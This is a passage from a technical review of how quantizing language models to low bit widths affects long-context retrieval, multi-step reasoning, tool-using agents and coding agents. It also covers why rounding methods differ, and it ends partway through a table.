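Tests beyond 128K tokens are still rare. *TileQuant* (2026) keeps selected blocks of a model's weights in floating point and rounds the rest. It includes a test of question answering over several documents, with inputs of 16K to 256K tokens. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta designed for inputs of up to 128K, so a low score at 256K may be due more to that limit than to rounding.

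Perplexity would be an easy substitute for these tests if it revealed the damage, but the evidence so far covers only short texts. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, measured it for Llama-3.2-1B at 1K to 8K tokens. Over that range, the full-precision model improved from 13.8 to 11.2 and the 4-bit AWQ version from 15.2 to 12.6, so the gap stayed at 1.4. In *Few Bits, One Law* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 2-bit cache had about 1.7 times the perplexity of the original at 2K, 4K and 8K tokens. Its developers used quantization-aware training, partly on 8K-token sequences.

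A steady gap up to 8K tokens is unsurprising, since retrieval also holds up well at that length. Comparisons beyond 8K need more care because samples can be scarce. *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of 4-bit rounding and position encoding, measures perplexity at up to 131,072 tokens, but one of its two text collections supplies 24 samples at 2K and only one at 128K, so the study compares methods only at the same length. Even with enough samples, perplexity might barely rise when retrieval fails, as it does when facts are lost, if only a few tokens depend on something tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

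## Multi-step reasoning and tool use

Suppose that a task takes 50 steps and that a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the task, the model completes it with probability

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

If a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and the task requires 50 independent steps to all succeed, the model completes it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. If rounding lowers the success rate of each step to 98 percent, that probability falls to 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36, so the model would complete two fifths fewer tasks. A test of single steps would show a loss of only one percentage point, which on 1,000 questions could be chance.

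This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the model never recovers from an error, and that the quantized model takes as many steps as the original. If both models repaired half of their errors, the original would complete 78 percent of tasks instead of 61, and the quantized model 61 percent instead of 36. If the quantized model repaired nothing and needed 60 steps instead of 50, it would complete 30 percent. If errors cluster in a few tasks, both models complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

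### Reasoning models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Reasoning models write out their working, often for thousands of tokens, before answering. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested seven of them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows four that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test. The W8A8 and W4A4 versions also store the KV cache at 8 and 4 bits.

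| Parameters | BF16 average | Change at W8A8 (points) | Change at W4A16 | Change at W4A4 | Change at W3A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −10.3 | −16.6 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −10.4 | −6.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.3 | −3.2 |

Liu and colleagues call W8A8 lossless because, for every model, at least one of the three methods they tried stayed within a point of the baseline. Choosing the best of three methods afterwards makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the table uses a single method for all four models, and its worst W8A8 loss is only 1.3 points. The W8A8 models multiply 8-bit numbers throughout answers thousands of tokens long, so they are better evidence for the precision discount than W4A16 models.

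The model lost more accuracy on harder tests. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 mixes easy and hard competition problems, and GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems. With 3-bit weights, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45.0 to 30.0 percent on AIME, from 94.6 to 89.8 on MATH-500 and from 91.4 to 89.0 on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues say the loss on harder tests is up to four times the loss on easier ones, but here the loss on AIME is about six times the loss on GSM8K.

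The paper's own example of compounding errors is weaker evidence. With W4A4, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K, but the AIME set has only 120 problems, so 4.2 points is five problems. It is also unclear why scores fall more on hard tests. The answers are longer, as the compounding argument requires, but the models are also less certain on each problem to begin with. GSM8K scores are above 90 percent, so many of those answers would probably stay correct despite an error.

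With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B lost 15.0 points on AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's text lost 10.0. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that learning from a stronger model's reasoning produces sturdier internal representations, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that.

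A large model at low precision still outperformed a small one at high precision when their file sizes were equal, as Dettmers and Zettlemoyer had found on simpler tasks. Two 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits, each taking about as much memory as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, scored around 17 percent higher on the programming test.

A low-bit model can lose much of its reasoning ability while its scores on standard benchmarks barely change. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, to 3 bits with a method called HQQ. Its average on six reasoning and programming tests fell from 72.5 to 55.4 percent, while its average on three tests of common sense and general knowledge fell only from 63.7 to 62.7 percent. With another method, AWQ, the averages fell by 26.8 and 3.3 points.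 Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise, but the reasoning losses are far too large to be.

### Whether quantized models write more

A quantized model might keep its accuracy by producing longer outputs. Liu and colleagues state in their summary that quantized models don't do this, while Lian and colleagues conclude that quantized models often do. Most of the disagreement disappears when the same bit widths are compared.

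Liu and colleagues found that output lengths stayed close to the original model's at W8A8 and W4A16 but grew at W3A16 and W4A4, especially for the smallest model. Lian and colleagues also found most of the increase in length at 3 bits. They measured the average number of reasoning tokens on each of the six tests, calculated the percentage change from BF16, and averaged the six percentages. The table shows these averages for Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model.

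| Model | Weights | Change in accuracy on the six tests (points) | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit GPTQ | −0.9 | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit AWQ | +0.7 | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit GPTQ | −5.4 | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit AWQ | −26.8 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit GPTQ | −0.2 | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit AWQ | −0.7 | +14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit GPTQ | −0.1 | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit AWQ | −6.4 | +33% |

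The 276 percent comes largely from one programming test, on which Qwen3-4B wrote more than ten times as much as before. Without that test, the average increase is 140 percent. At 4 bits, the tuned methods raised the count by 4 to 14 percent, and plain rounding to the nearest level by about 43 percent. An increase of 4 to 14 percent could easily go unnoticed in Liu and colleagues' coarser comparison, and some of it may be chance because each test has so few questions.

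The 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B was as accurate as the original but wrote 19 percent more tokens, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit weights made generation only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast per token, so a model that writes 20 to 40 percent more tokens loses the whole gain. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at BF16 and 292 seconds at 4 bits.

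A short limit on output length can also hide this extra computation. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B on graduate-level science questions with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the 16-bit model's accuracy improved, while the 2-bit model's accuracy barely changed and its reasoning grew much longer. A test with the 4,000-token limit would have cut off the extra text and made the 2-bit model appear to need less computation than it does.

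Lian and colleagues also split the questions by whether the full-precision Qwen3-30B had answered correctly. The quantized versions wrote extra text mainly on the questions it had got right. On those it had got wrong, the changes in length were smaller and less regular, and some versions wrote less. Lian and colleagues conclude that the quantized model has a valid route to the answer but needs more intermediate work to follow it.

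Some of this contrast would probably appear without any rounding, because luck affects length as well as accuracy. A second run would tend to produce longer working where the first happened to go smoothly, and shorter working where it rambled. Lian and colleagues did not include a second full-precision run for comparison. But the contrast was much larger at 3 bits than at 4, which chance variation alone would not explain.

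### Right answers that a model abandons

When quantization lowers a model's accuracy, its reasoning often gets longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of the smallest of the models trained on R1's output. Rounding its weights to 3 bits with AWQ cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and raised its average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With 3-bit GPTQ, accuracy was 71.6 percent at 6,800 tokens. Across 28 combinations of model and method, larger losses of accuracy tended to come with larger increases in length (rank correlation −0.73).

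Lotfi and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by cause. They labelled some by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched theirs more than 95 percent of the time, and had it label the rest. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the correct solution at some point but did not give it as its answer.

| MATH-500, 500 problems | BF16 | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|
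| Wrong answers | 72 | 265 |
| Overthinking errors | 19 | 139 |
| All other errors | 53 | 126 |

Overthinking therefore caused 52 percent of the errors at 3 bits, up from 26 percent. Lotfi and colleagues argue that quantized reasoning models can still solve the problems but fail because they cannot stop. The last row of the table contradicts the strong version of that claim, because other errors also more than doubled. Even if the 3-bit model had kept every correct answer it reached, it would have scored about 75 percent, well below the original. A model that writes four times as much also has more chances to come across the right answer, so it may not have reliably solved some of the 139.

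On the same text, the KL divergence between the original and rounded models' next-token probabilities was largest at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and smallest at mathematical and formatting symbols. It also rose steeply with the original model's uncertainty about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Benchmark flips show the same pattern, in that rounding mostly changes choices that were already close. At a word such as "wait", a changed choice may make the model recheck work that was correct.

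Some models get stuck repeating themselves at 2 bits and never finish. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 2-bit weights on nine tests and found two kinds of looping. In what they call path-finding failure, the model starts looping before it produces an answer. In commitment failure, it produces an answer but keeps checking and restating it. Across combinations of model and test, larger increases in looping tended to come with larger drops in accuracy (correlation −0.85).

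The damage depended heavily on model size. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no visible damage on GSM8K, while the 8-billion-parameter model looped on most tests and fell to 17.2 percent on MATH-500. On three common-sense tests, the larger model usually finished its reasoning normally but was wrong more often. Those errors look more like lost or misapplied facts than a failure to stop.

### Recovering accuracy by changing how the model reasons

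If a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, changing how it chooses words should recover some of the lost accuracy without changing its weights. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the model's scores for 50 hesitation words before it chose each token. Across five models, three rounding methods and five tests, this shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average, and accuracy mostly held or improved.

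Two control experiments support the explanation. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, and penalising the 50 tokens that rounding had affected least made the reasoning up to 41 percent longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percent. On MATH-500, the original penalty removed up to 58 percent of the overthinking errors at 3 bits and improved accuracy by up to 14.2 percent, which closes only part of a gap of nearly 39 points.

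Less selective methods worked less well. Lian and colleagues penalised every token that had already appeared, which shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning but often made it less accurate, perhaps because mathematical work has to repeat numbers and symbols. Instructing the 4-bit model not to restate earlier steps shortened its reasoning on a programming test by 30 percent, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 81 percent.

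Alimaskina and colleagues combined the 2-bit model with occasional help from the 16-bit one. In one method, the 16-bit model wrote a short plan for the 2-bit model to follow. In the other, which they call loop rescue, software detected repeated text and then either accepted an answer the 2-bit model had already given or passed the problem to the 16-bit model. Loop rescue raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2 to 74.2 percent. The two methods together raised Qwen3-32B's score from 65.0 to 87.2 percent.

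The 16-bit model solved some of those problems itself, so the recovered scores overstate what the 2-bit model can do. The plans, which are more informative, helped most where the 2-bit model couldn't keep its reasoning on course, and hardly at all where it finished normally with a wrong answer. A plan can keep a model on track, but it doesn't seem able to restore facts lost when the weights were rounded.

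The text used to calibrate the rounding also affects the length of the model's reasoning. When Lian and colleagues calibrated 3-bit GPTQ for Qwen3-4B on Wikipedia articles, the model averaged 28 percent accuracy and 30,000 reasoning tokens. When they calibrated it on mathematical reasoning written by the original model, it reached 65 percent with 12,000 tokens, compared with 73 percent and 8,500 tokens at BF16. Their main tests used the mathematical reasoning, so the many downloadable builds calibrated on ordinary prose may be worse than the table above suggests.

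### Agents and the errors that a benchmark forgives

An agent is a model that uses software tools, often over many turns, reading each result before deciding what to do next. The compounding argument seems to fit agents especially well, and the first broad test of quantized agents appeared to support it. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and found that 4-bit weights lowered performance by 1 to 3 percent on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10 to 15 percent on what they call real-world applications.

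The tool-use test measures separate abilities, such as choosing the right tool or understanding its output, on thousands of items. The application tests consist of complete tasks in simulated settings, including science experiments and text adventure games. If small errors compound, the loss should be larger on complete tasks, as it was. But each application test had only 20 to 90 environments, so a 10-point drop for one model on one test could be chance. The two kinds of test also differ in ways other than the number of steps.

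Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, recorded every tool call, so the arithmetic can be checked directly. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Its two domains, retail and telecom, have 114 tasks each, and the agent attempted each task four times. Four models ran in both domains and two ran only in telecom, which makes ten combinations of model and domain, each with 456 conversations at each precision. The 4-bit models had 16-bit activations and a 16-bit cache.

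The final score did not change significantly in any of the ten. In one, Google's Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7 percent of telecom tasks at BF16 and 65.4 percent at 4 bits. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool not on its list rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. Nearly all of these were real tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone.

The agent often completed tasks despite failed calls. At BF16 it made 7.3 calls per conversation, and about a fifth of them failed. The formula from the start of this section, which assumes that any failed call ruins the task, therefore predicts that it would complete 21 percent of tasks. At 4 bits it made 9.4 calls per conversation, and the formula predicts 1 percent. The actual completion rate was about three times the prediction at BF16 and about sixty times at 4 bits.

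The main reason is that τ²-bench ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, and the agent sees an error message after each one. In conversations with at least one failed call, the agent recovered 55 percent of the time at both precisions. But rounding raised the number of failed calls per conversation from 1.45 to 3.64, and the number of conversations with five or more failures from 51 to 173.

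Jang and colleagues then used the logs to calculate how many successful conversations had stayed within stricter limits on failures. The 4-bit model was 1.3 points behind with ten failures allowed, 7.5 points behind with five, and 16.7 points behind with two. They did not rerun the agent under the stricter limits, but the estimate is a reasonable guide to settings where mistakes do more harm, such as sending payments or deleting files.

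The retry allowance only partly explains why the score held up. The 4-bit agent used up all ten allowed failures in 46 conversations, compared with 5 at BF16, and scored zero in all 46. The overall score still fell by only 1.3 points, so the agent would probably have failed most of those tasks anyway. The simple formula also exaggerates the damage because errors clustered in tasks that were already going badly.

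The 4-bit agent's new errors were also of the same kind as the original's. Of its 1,646 calls to tools outside its list, only 3 named a tool that the original had never tried to use. Its error rate was between 1.3 and 2.0 times the original's at every stage, and rounding did not make it progressively worse as conversations went on. Liu and colleagues and Lian and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate over a long sequence, but for these tool calls the evidence points to a roughly constant extra risk at each step.

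The only other combination with a significant rise in wrong tool names involved Qwen-3.5-27B, where they went from 0.26 to 1.21 percent of calls. The Qwen-3.6 models almost never named a wrong tool at either precision. Jang and colleagues infer that rounding amplifies faults a model already has, so users can screen for risk by measuring the error rate before they quantize. A high initial rate does not always lead to a significant rise, since another Gemma model went only from 19.3 to 23.1 percent, which was not significant. With 8-bit weights, no telecom model made significantly more of these errors.

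A simple change to the prompt removed most of the problem. After each failed call, the software showed the agent the list of available tools and asked it to diagnose the error and try again, up to three times.

| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | BF16 | 4-bit | BF16 with repair prompt | 4-bit with repair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls outside the tool list | 19.5% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
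| Conversations that used up ten failures | 5 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 71.3% |

The 4-bit agent completed more tasks with the prompt than the original had without it. This was the only significant gain among the five telecom models tested with the prompt. The agent could still follow the tool list when reminded of it, so it had not lost the ability in any deep sense.

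### Coding agents

A coding agent can also recover from mistakes by running its program and reading the errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four coding models on 115 programming-contest problems, with three attempts at each. The agents could run their code up to five times per problem before submitting. The quantized versions had 4-bit weights, rounded with AWQ or GPTQ.

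None of the eight comparisons with BF16 showed a statistically significant loss, but the test was so hard that it could detect only a large one. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, succeeded in only 48 of 345 attempts (13.9 percent) at BF16. With AWQ it succeeded in 37, almost a quarter fewer. Scores fell in all six comparisons for the Qwen models. The results are consistent with either no loss or a substantial one.

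The smallest Qwen model changed more clearly in how it reached its answers. At BF16, it solved 17 attempts without running any code and 10 after running it. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. The total scores, 27 and 25, don't show this change. The quantized model may have started to use the tool more often without losing any ability, but its score could drop much more if it were deployed without a way to run code.

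By contrast, Mistral's Devstral made a valid tool call on 8.7 percent of attempts at BF16 and 1.2 percent with GPTQ. Most of its calls had the wrong format even before rounding, so its results reflect a mismatch between the model and the test software more than the effect of quantization. Still, its failures shifted significantly from programs that crashed towards programs that gave wrong answers or ran too long.

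### Tool use at 3 and 2 bits

At lower bit widths, recovery no longer keeps the scores level. Lian and colleagues ran two models on a test that requires several rounds of tool calls. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.1 to 50.9 percent and Qwen3-30B from 55.9 to 54.1 percent. With 3-bit weights, they fell to 31.4 and 47.3 percent. The number of tool calls hardly changed, but the models wrote up to 24 percent more reasoning around them. The test's limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens per step may have cut off some useful work and added to the 3-bit loss.

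*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models using GGUF files from 8 bits down to 2.6 bits, labelled 2-bit in the table below. Requests were in Polish and tool names were in English. Most tasks required a chain of calls to weather tools, with later calls depending on earlier results. The scoring was much stricter than in τ²-bench, because one badly formatted call failed the whole task even if the model recovered. The table shows the share of 67 tasks that each model passed.

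| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion parameters | 81% | 84% | 75% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron, 7 billion | 45% | 46% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| Llama-PLLuM, 8 billion | 19% | 18% | 10% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

The scores of all three models collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit files. At higher bit widths, scores varied without declining steadily, even though a single formatting error was enough to cause failure. The largest model's lower score at 4 bits is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Prejzner attributes the shared threshold to the GGUF format at 2 to 3 bits, but all three models are small and adapted for Polish.

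The models failed in different ways at 2 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model's typical failed run took four steps and 9,139 tokens. The 11-billion-parameter model's took one step and about 1,500 tokens, fewer than its successful runs. In 37 of its 64 failures, it answered at once without calling any tool, and all but one of those answers gave a temperature or forecast, or said an alert had been sent, with no tool result to support it. Fifteen of them repeated the 7.5°C from an example sentence in the model's instructions. A rise in output length would therefore not have worked as a warning sign for this model.

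The scoring rules affected the apparent threshold too. In an earlier version of the test, some correct answers were decimals such as 7.76, and a model that sensibly rounded an intermediate result got the wrong final answer. This affected 14 of the 96 arithmetic failures and made the collapse appear to occur between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner rewrote the problems so that intermediate rounding made no difference, the collapse occurred between 3 and 2 bits.

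## Whether the loss comes from too few bits or from how the rounding is done

Every loss described so far was measured at a particular bit width with a particular rounding method. A network that fails at 4 bits doesn't need more than 4 if different rounding or training would make it work at 4. The precision discount depends on the fewest bits a network could work with, but most tests show only how it performs with one convenient method.

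If a better rounding method avoids a loss at the same bit width, the width didn't cause that loss. Even when a loss remains under every known method, testing can't prove that the width caused it, because someone may find a better method later. The smallest loss anyone has reached at a given width is therefore an upper limit on the damage from the width itself.

### Values that rounding deletes

One outlier can push most of the values in its group into the deadzone, where they round to zero. The crest factor, the largest value divided by the group's root mean square (its typical size), measures how bad this is. In a group with a crest factor of 28, the 4-bit deadzone covers every value up to twice the typical size.

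Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured crest factors in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The input to the last matrix in each layer had the highest crest factors, with averages from 27 to 47. Rounding this input to 4 bits turned 93 to 98 percent of its values into zeros, and those values held 19 to 31 percent of its energy (the sum of its squared values).

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether deleting values does more harm than blurring them. They rounded the activations at a single point in four small models and left everything else at full precision, then replaced the rounding error with other disturbances of the same size. In the main test, induction, a sequence of random tokens repeats, and the model has to copy the token that came next the first time. The other test was the recall of random key-value pairs. The table shows the median share of its original accuracy that a model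 kept.

| Disturbance | Induction | Key-value recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Random noise as large as the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| The 3-bit errors with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
| 3-bit rounding after rotating the values | 0.980 | 0.694 |

Noise as large as the 3-bit rounding error left two thirds of the ability to copy, while the real error left almost none. The most informative control randomizes the sign of each error but keeps its size. A value of 0.05 that rounds to zero has an error of −0.05. If the sign is random, about half of such values become zero and the others double to 0.10, so a sum over thousands of them stays close to correct. Real rounding sets them all to zero, so their combined contribution is lost.

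Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar pattern when they rounded the inputs of every linear layer. At 6 bits without rotation, noise the same size as the rounding error did only about half as much damage to induction. At 4 bits without rotation, perplexity rose from 7.46 to 142 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 8.82 to 35,162 in Qwen3-1.7B, but with rotation it rose only to 8.42 and 11.16. Testing only without rotation would have wrongly suggested that these networks can't run on 4-bit activations.

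A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, failed at a precision one bit lower. In the single-point test without rotation, it kept 98 percent of its induction accuracy at 3 bits. At 2 bits it kept 9 percent, compared with 87 percent under noise of the same size.

### Rotating the values before rounding

A rotation multiplies the list of values by a matrix before rounding and reverses the multiplication afterwards:

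x̂ = Hᵀ Q(Hx)

Here x is the list of values, Q is the rounding, H is the rotation matrix and Hᵀ is its transpose, which undoes the rotation, so x would come back unchanged without the rounding. A common choice for H is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, so every output mixes all the inputs with weights of equal size.

Plain 4-bit rounding of the four numbers 9, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.6 uses a step of 1.29 and rounds all but the 9 to zero. The rotation turns the numbers into 4.38, 4.68, 4.93 and 4.03, which have no outlier, so the step falls to 0.70. Rounding these and rotating back gives 9.15, 0, 0 and −0.70. The −0.6 is no longer rounded to zero, and the total squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.12.

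Rotation helps longer lists more, because rotating n values together spreads out an outlier and divides its size by √n. The factor is 2 for four values and about 99 for 9,728. After a full rotation, every input that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured had a crest factor between 3.5 and 3.9, close to that of random numbers from a bell curve. Rounding the worst input then turned about a fifth of its values into zeros, but those values had held only 0.5 percent of its energy.

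The rotation has to cover the whole list to work this well. QuaRot, the software they started from, can build Hadamard matrices only for certain widths, and 9,728, the width of one input in Qwen3-4B, isn't among them. Rotating 19 separate blocks of 512 values would leave an outlier's energy inside its block, so they arranged the values in a grid of 76 by 128 and mixed them along both directions, which amounts to one rotation of the full width. The table shows how much Qwen3-4B lost with 4-bit activations under each scheme.

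| Test | Original score | Points lost, 19 blocks | Points lost, full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (stored facts) | 47.3 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| NQ-Open (stored facts) | 22.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| CoQA (questions on a short passage) | 83.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Recall from documents in the prompt | 83.1 | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| LongBench (questions on longer documents) | 34.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The losses on the first two tests are averages over three random rotations, and the others come from one. The full-width rotation removed nearly all of the loss on recall from documents and, in all three runs, about half of the loss on TriviaQA. Perplexity fell from 10.29 to 8.67, compared with 7.90 for the original model. The rotation also takes extra arithmetic. When the model processes thousands of tokens at once, this is about a quarter as much as the matrix multiplication that follows.

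Qwen3-4B benefited most from the full-width rotation. In Qwen2.5-7B the rotation cut the TriviaQA loss from 3.8 to 1.8 points, but the improvement was clear in only one of the three runs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it made no clear difference. The crest factors under block rotation predicted this order. They were 6.1 for Qwen3-4B, 4.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked 42 popular open models and found 10 with a width that QuaRot can't rotate in one piece.

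Clipping the largest values can also reduce the loss. Llama-3.2-3B lost 5.9 points on TriviaQA with the best clipping limit and 11.6 without clipping. Both versions used rotation and 4-bit activations.

### What rotation did not recover

Qwen3-4B still lost about an eighth of its TriviaQA score and a seventh of its LongBench score after the full-width rotation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried several ways to remove the remaining loss. Training the rotation, for example, improved Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity from 10.86 to 10.62 but worsened its key-value recall by 3.6 points and left its closed-book scores about the same.

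They also found the attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens) through which most of the recall damage passed. Keeping the ten most important heads at 8 bits closed 23 to 34 percent of the gap in key-value recall and affected less than 1 percent of the model's multiplications. But none of the versions they tested on natural questions, including some with 30 heads at 8 bits, improved significantly on TriviaQA, NQ-Open or LongBench.

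Once the values have been rotated, the error behaves much more like random noise, and the damage depends mainly on its size. For example, stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out to zero, but it roughly doubles their power (their average square), and it did worse than ordinary rounding in every model. The size of the error depends directly on the bit width. Going from 4 bits to 3 widens the step between adjacent levels from a seventh of the largest value to a third, which makes the error's power about five times as large.

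The remaining loss is therefore more likely than the original loss to be a real effect of bit width, but it is still only an upper limit on that effect. In these tests, all the activations of one token shared a single step size, whereas some newer formats use a separate one for every 16 values. The models were also small, and larger ones tend to lose less.

### Why results differ most at 3 bits

The same question applies to weights, which most people round without touching the activations. In August 2026, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, compared four rounding methods on ten models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and eleven tests. They scored each quantized model by its retention:

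retention = 100 × (quantized accuracy − guessing) / (original accuracy − guessing)

A score of 100 means no loss, and zero means the model does no better than guessing. The table shows two of the models.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, 4-bit | Llama-3-8B, 3-bit | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit | Qwen3-14B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 91.6 | 39.3 | 96.9 | 64.0 |
| AWQ | 90.3 | 73.4 | 96.1 | 87.1 |
| GPTQ | 93.6 | 67.5 | 98.1 | 90.8 |
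| SpQR | 98.1 | 88.5 | 98.7 | 94.5 |

The choice of method makes a difference of at most 8 points at 4 bits in these two models, but 49 points at 3 bits in Llama-3-8B. SpQR has an unfair advantage because it keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision and so uses more than 3 bits on average. AWQ, which doesn't have this advantage, still retained nearly twice as much as plain rounding.

Retention also varies with the task and the size of the model. Llama-3-8B, rounded to 3 bits with GPTQ, retained 85 percent on common-sense questions, 58 percent on knowledge and 60 percent on reasoning. Among Qwen3 models with 3-bit GPTQ, average retention rose from 31 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 72 percent at 4 billion and 88 percent at 14 billion (the paper also gives 91 percent for the 14-billion model). At 2 bits every size retained less than 9 percent, but Zhou and colleagues tried only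 GPTQ at 2 bits.

Some of the extreme differences come from methods failing on particular models. When Zhao and colleagues rounded the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 3 bits, its average accuracy was 69.5 percent with AWQ, 40.5 percent with GPTQ and, with OmniQuant, 22.2 percent, about the level of guessing. Rotating the weights doesn't help in every setting. QuIP, which does this, reached only 26.8 percent in the same test, though at 2 bits it was the best of the four methods on the older LLaMA and Llama 2 models.

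The older models also lost less accuracy at low precision. At 2 bits, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 48.5 percent with its best method, while the best result for Llama 3 of the same size was 29.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's much larger training set, which would leave less redundancy in each weight. The two generations differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training set size.

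Zhou and colleagues explain the variation with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of a layer's correct output with the energy of the error from rounding. On a logarithmic scale it splits into three parts:

signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M is large when the rounding errors are small compared with the weights. S measures how strongly the task's activations excite the original weights, and N how strongly they excite the errors. Changing the bit width acts almost entirely through M. Changing the rounding method alters both M and N, because two methods can make errors of similar size that the activations excite to different degrees. The task affects only S and N. School mathematics had a lower ratio than common-sense questions or ordinary text, mainly because its N was larger, so the same rounded weights disturbed it more.

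Errors also grow or shrink as they pass through the network. If R is the accumulated error entering a layer, relative to the signal, the error leaving it is roughly G × R + Q, where G is the layer's amplification and Q is the new error it adds. If 30 layers each add an error of 1 percent, the total is 30 percent with G = 1 and 66 percent with G = 1.05. The smaller Qwen3 models amplified errors through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or shrank them slightly. This may be one reason large models lose less at the same bit width.

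The ratio ordered pairs of settings correctly 98 percent of the time when they differed only in bit width, and 87 to 89 percent of the time when they differed only in method. The correlation is strong, but Zhou and colleagues did not intervene on the errors to test whether they cause the losses.

### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

Most of the same researchers also studied what goes wrong inside a model. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether failure at 2 bits is just a more severe form of failure at 4 bits. They rounded the weights of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly with GPTQ, and gave the models prompts such as "The capital of [country] is".

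At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 27 percent of the facts it had answered correctly, and each of the other three models lost about 12 percent. These figures leave out any facts the models gained. The right answer usually stayed among the model's top few choices. When Zhou and colleagues copied the full-precision activations into the 4-bit model at the last token of the subject's name, the right answer became much more likely, so the later layers could still use the information. They call this kind of failure "signal degradation".

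At 2 bits, copying in the correct activations didn't help. More than 30 percent of the values that switch neurons on or off had changed sign, and the neurons that fired most strongly were almost entirely different. Rounding only the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits cut its accuracy from 100 to 65 percent on facts that the 4-bit model had kept. Rounding the first six layers cut it to 2.5 percent, with the other layers still at 16 bits. Zhou and colleagues call this computation collapse.

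They repaired much of the 4-bit damage without any training. They kept the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at 8 bits, and protected the most vulnerable weights in the Qwen and Gemma models wherever they occurred. This raised the average width to only 4.1 to 4.25 bits. They then amplified the output of the layer with the most confident prediction. The table shows the share of lost facts that were recovered.

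| Model | With protected weights | With amplification as well |
|---|---|---|
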